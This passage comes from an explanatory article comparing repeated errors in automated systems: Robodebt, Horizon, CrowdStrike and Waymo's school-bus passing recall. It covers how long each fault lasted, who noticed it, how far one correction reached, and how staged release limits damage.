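| Waymo | September 2025, from the company's monitoring and a video | December 2025, when it announced a recall | Software update finished in November 2025; regulators are investigating whether it worked | 3,067 vehicles; no known collisions from this fault |

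Of the five, only Waymo's system is AI in the modern sense of software that learns from examples. The others failed because of rules or code that people had written. (CrowdStrike uses AI to detect attacks, but the fault was in ordinary code.)

The faults in Robodebt, MiDAS and the CrowdStrike update were repeatable, as were some of Horizon's many faults. One Horizon fault, which an engineer could reproduce, recorded the same delivery of cash several times if a clerk kept pressing a key while the screen was frozen. Others were intermittent because they depended on the timing of messages between computers. Waymo's fault followed a pattern, since it affected encounters with stopped school buses, but it is hard to say whether it was repeatable, because no car meets exactly the same traffic twice.

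### Who could see the failure, and who listened?

The three clearly repeatable faults lasted 78 minutes, nearly two years and more than three years, so repeatability can't explain why organisations stopped one so much sooner than the others. A better explanation is that a crashed computer is obvious to its owner, while a wrong debt notice looks much like a correct one.

Robodebt's victims had particular trouble recognising the mistake. The notices didn't explain the calculation, and people had to find payslips from up to five years earlier, although the agency's website had advised keeping them for only six months. Many never received the first letter, because the agency sent it to an old address or an online account they no longer used. The royal commission into the scheme describes these problems in its overview, reprinted as Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

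But poor visibility explains only the first few months. By January 2017, newspapers and social media were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and a national welfare organisation had written to the minister to explain the averaging error. By then, 99,404 people had received debts based on averaging under the new online system. The total eventually reached about 433,000. That figure includes people from earlier trials, but most of the harm still seems to have come after the public warnings.

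Officials also received warnings that the public couldn't see. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The agency recalculated those debts but kept using averaging for everyone else, which was easier to do because the tribunal didn't publish the rulings. Outside solicitors reached the same conclusion as the tribunal in a draft opinion in August 2018, but nobody asked them to finalise it. The government changed course only after two people had sued in the Federal Court and the government's most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, had agreed with the critics in September 2019.

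Because the error followed a pattern, the tribunal's reasons for finding one debt wrong applied to every debt calculated the same way. The agency should have been able to use the rulings to find other wrong debts, but it treated each successful appeal as an isolated mistake.

Similarly, the Post Office told many branch managers that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, so they had no reason to suspect a common cause. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the managers had little access to the records that might have provided that evidence. Journalists described several of the cases in 2009, but the Post Office kept prosecuting people for years.

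Waymo responded much faster, perhaps partly because the people affected had better evidence. Every school bus in Austin, Texas, has several cameras to record drivers who pass it illegally. A school district with videos and its own police force is also harder to ignore than one person disputing a debt. But no bus driver had reported the Waymo cars, and the district reviewed its footage only after hearing about an incident in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

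These five cases became well known because of the damage they did, so they don't show how long faults usually last. A fault that an organisation corrects in an afternoon rarely makes the news. The cases also can't show exactly how much a more receptive organisation would have helped. Still, Robodebt is strong evidence that people can notice a repeatable error, find its cause and explain it clearly without getting anyone to correct it.

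Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address the harm a repeated error does before it is stopped. It recommended that the government publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and consider giving an official body the power to audit those decisions. It also recommended better ways for front-line staff to report problems and a system for publishing important tribunal rulings.

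### What one correction can reach

One repair to a program corrects the future decisions of every copy at once, but past decisions may need more work.

When Australia stopped averaging in November 2019, the change applied everywhere. The common fault also made it easier to compensate people together. In 2020, the government agreed to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, so people didn't have to sue individually. By contrast, British appeal judges spent years examining Horizon convictions one by one before Parliament overturned the rest.

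Even so, compensation for Robodebt continued until 2026. Beach (2026) approved a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* after the royal commission's evidence led to the original being reopened. The New Daily (2026) put the additional settlement at A$548.5 million and the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The wider package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

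Another miscalculation of Australian welfare debts involved A$4.31 billion and almost three million people, according to the University of Sydney (2025). The welfare department conceded that the debts were unlawful, and a court then approved a new method of calculating them. But the department still has to recalculate every old debt that way, including those people have already repaid.

A crashed computer may not be able to receive a correction. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet loaded it. Many computers that had already loaded it kept restarting and couldn't download the replacement, so technicians had to delete the file from them one at a time.

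### Did Waymo's correction work?

Waymo's cars are a better test of whether fleet-wide correction works, because the conditions favor it. Waymo owns all the cars and can update them remotely, so no customer could refuse the repair. There were also no wrong decisions to recalculate.

Waymo took the first steps to stop the error quickly. On 22 September 2025, its monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past it. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a repair and installed it on all the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

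NHTSA opened an investigation of an estimated 2,000 Waymo vehicles after a media report showed a video of one car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably occurred before. Because the cars share software, an error by one is good evidence about all of them, whereas one human driver passing a bus is little evidence about other drivers.

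However, the cars continued to pass school buses. The Austin school district complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that it had recorded 19 violations by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about its software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the repair, but that can't explain the violations from December onward. News reports and federal documents describe six more in Austin between 1 December and 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports another on 25 March.

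In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

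Most of the incidents came after the repair, but that doesn't prove the repair failed, because NHTSA had been collecting incidents for much longer after it than before. If the faulty software caused 1.5 incidents a week for nine weeks and the repair halved that rate, the later incidents would outnumber the earlier ones after 18 more weeks. Austin had six violations in the eight weeks after 20 November, compared with the 12 expected at the old rate, but the school holidays probably explain part of that fall. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate for the whole fleet.

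One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). If the repair only stopped cars from moving out of a bus's way, it could have worked perfectly in every car without preventing this violation. A regression test based on the original failures would also have missed it.

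Waymo's correction reached every copy within 12 days, but a year later nobody outside the company could confirm that it had solved the problem. The error the public saw, a car passing a school bus, had more than one cause, and each may need its own fix.

Human drivers aren't obviously safer. Five passed the same bus on 12 January. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the school district's police had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing school buses that school year, only 24 of them to Waymo. The assistant police chief thought Waymo still compared badly, because about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation.

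This statistic overstates how well people learn. One person meets far fewer school buses than a fleet does, and may avoid a second citation only because they don't meet another bus. If the police counted each Waymo car separately, most of the cars might also have only one citation. On the other hand, 24 is a small share of 7,000 partly because Austin has many more human drivers than driverless taxis. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of times it met a stopped bus. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying the company was confident that its cars were safer than people around school buses, but we can't tell from these counts whether they are.

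### Limiting the damage in advance

In a staged release, an organisation gives a new version of its software to a few users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. This can limit the damage from an unknown fault, but only if someone monitors the results and can stop the release or roll back to the previous version.

The benefit of releasing a new version to a few users first depends on how often the fault causes a failure. Suppose a faulty version would cause 1,000 failures a week if everyone had it, the company notices after ten failures, and repairs take two weeks. If everyone gets the new version at once, the company notices within two hours, but another 2,000 failures occur during the repair. If only 1% of users get it, the company takes a week to notice, but only 20 more failures occur during the repair, so the total falls from 2,010 to 30. A quick rollback would reduce both totals.

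This kind of protection is ideal for faults as obvious as CrowdStrike's. The company already released new versions of its main program in stages, but it sent frequent smaller updates, including the faulty one, to everyone at once. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and the company would probably have noticed in time to spare the other 8.4 million. CrowdStrike now releases these smaller updates in stages too, but this means some customers wait longer for updates designed to block new attacks.

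Staged release is much less useful against rare failures. Suppose a fault causes 1.5 incidents a week across a whole fleet, the rate that Austin alone recorded. If only 1% of the cars had the new software, the first incident would take more than a year on average, which is longer than any company is likely to wait.

Waymo's experience fits this calculation. Its faulty software dates from 20 August 2025, but the company didn't deploy it broadly until mid-September. The first failure that Waymo attributes to it occurred on 22 September, when most of the fleet probably already had it. The earlier, limited release evidently hadn't exposed the fault.

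Waymo also installed the repair in stages, which is sensible because a repair can introduce new faults, but the cars still waiting for it kept the original fault. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, nine days after the first cars received the repair. Going back to the software from before August might have been quicker, since the cars had not shown this behaviour then, but it would also have removed any improvements made since.

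A staged release won't help if nobody evaluates the first stage. Robodebt began with trials in 2015, in which only about 40% of people contacted the agency after receiving a letter. This was a clear sign that an automated version would calculate many debts without hearing from the person concerned. In July 2016, the agency began a limited release of the online system, the last part of which involved about 1,000 people. In September, the agency expanded the system to 20,000 notices a week without properly evaluating the trials or the manual version of the scheme.

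An unusual rate can be enough for this kind of monitoring, even without reference answers. Researchers in London, for example, noticed that an AI was recalling far more women after mammograms than radiologists were. A welfare agency could watch for a sudden rise in the number of debts, or in the share that people successfully appeal. It would have to decide beforehand what rate would make it stop, because otherwise it might explain away a bad result once it was counting on the savings.

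An organisation that can neither repair a fault quickly nor go back to an earlier version can still reduce the number of cases the system handles. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving for about four hours each morning and afternoon while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its software updates were sufficient.

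Waymo has also restricted where and when its cars drive because of other faults. After finding that its cars might drive into floodwater on faster roads, it tightened its limits on driving in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix. All the affected cars had the interim update by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. Waymo also restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars could enter closed construction zones at speed.

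Such restrictions protect people only while they are in force. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped driving on California freeways in November 2026 on the orders of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters".
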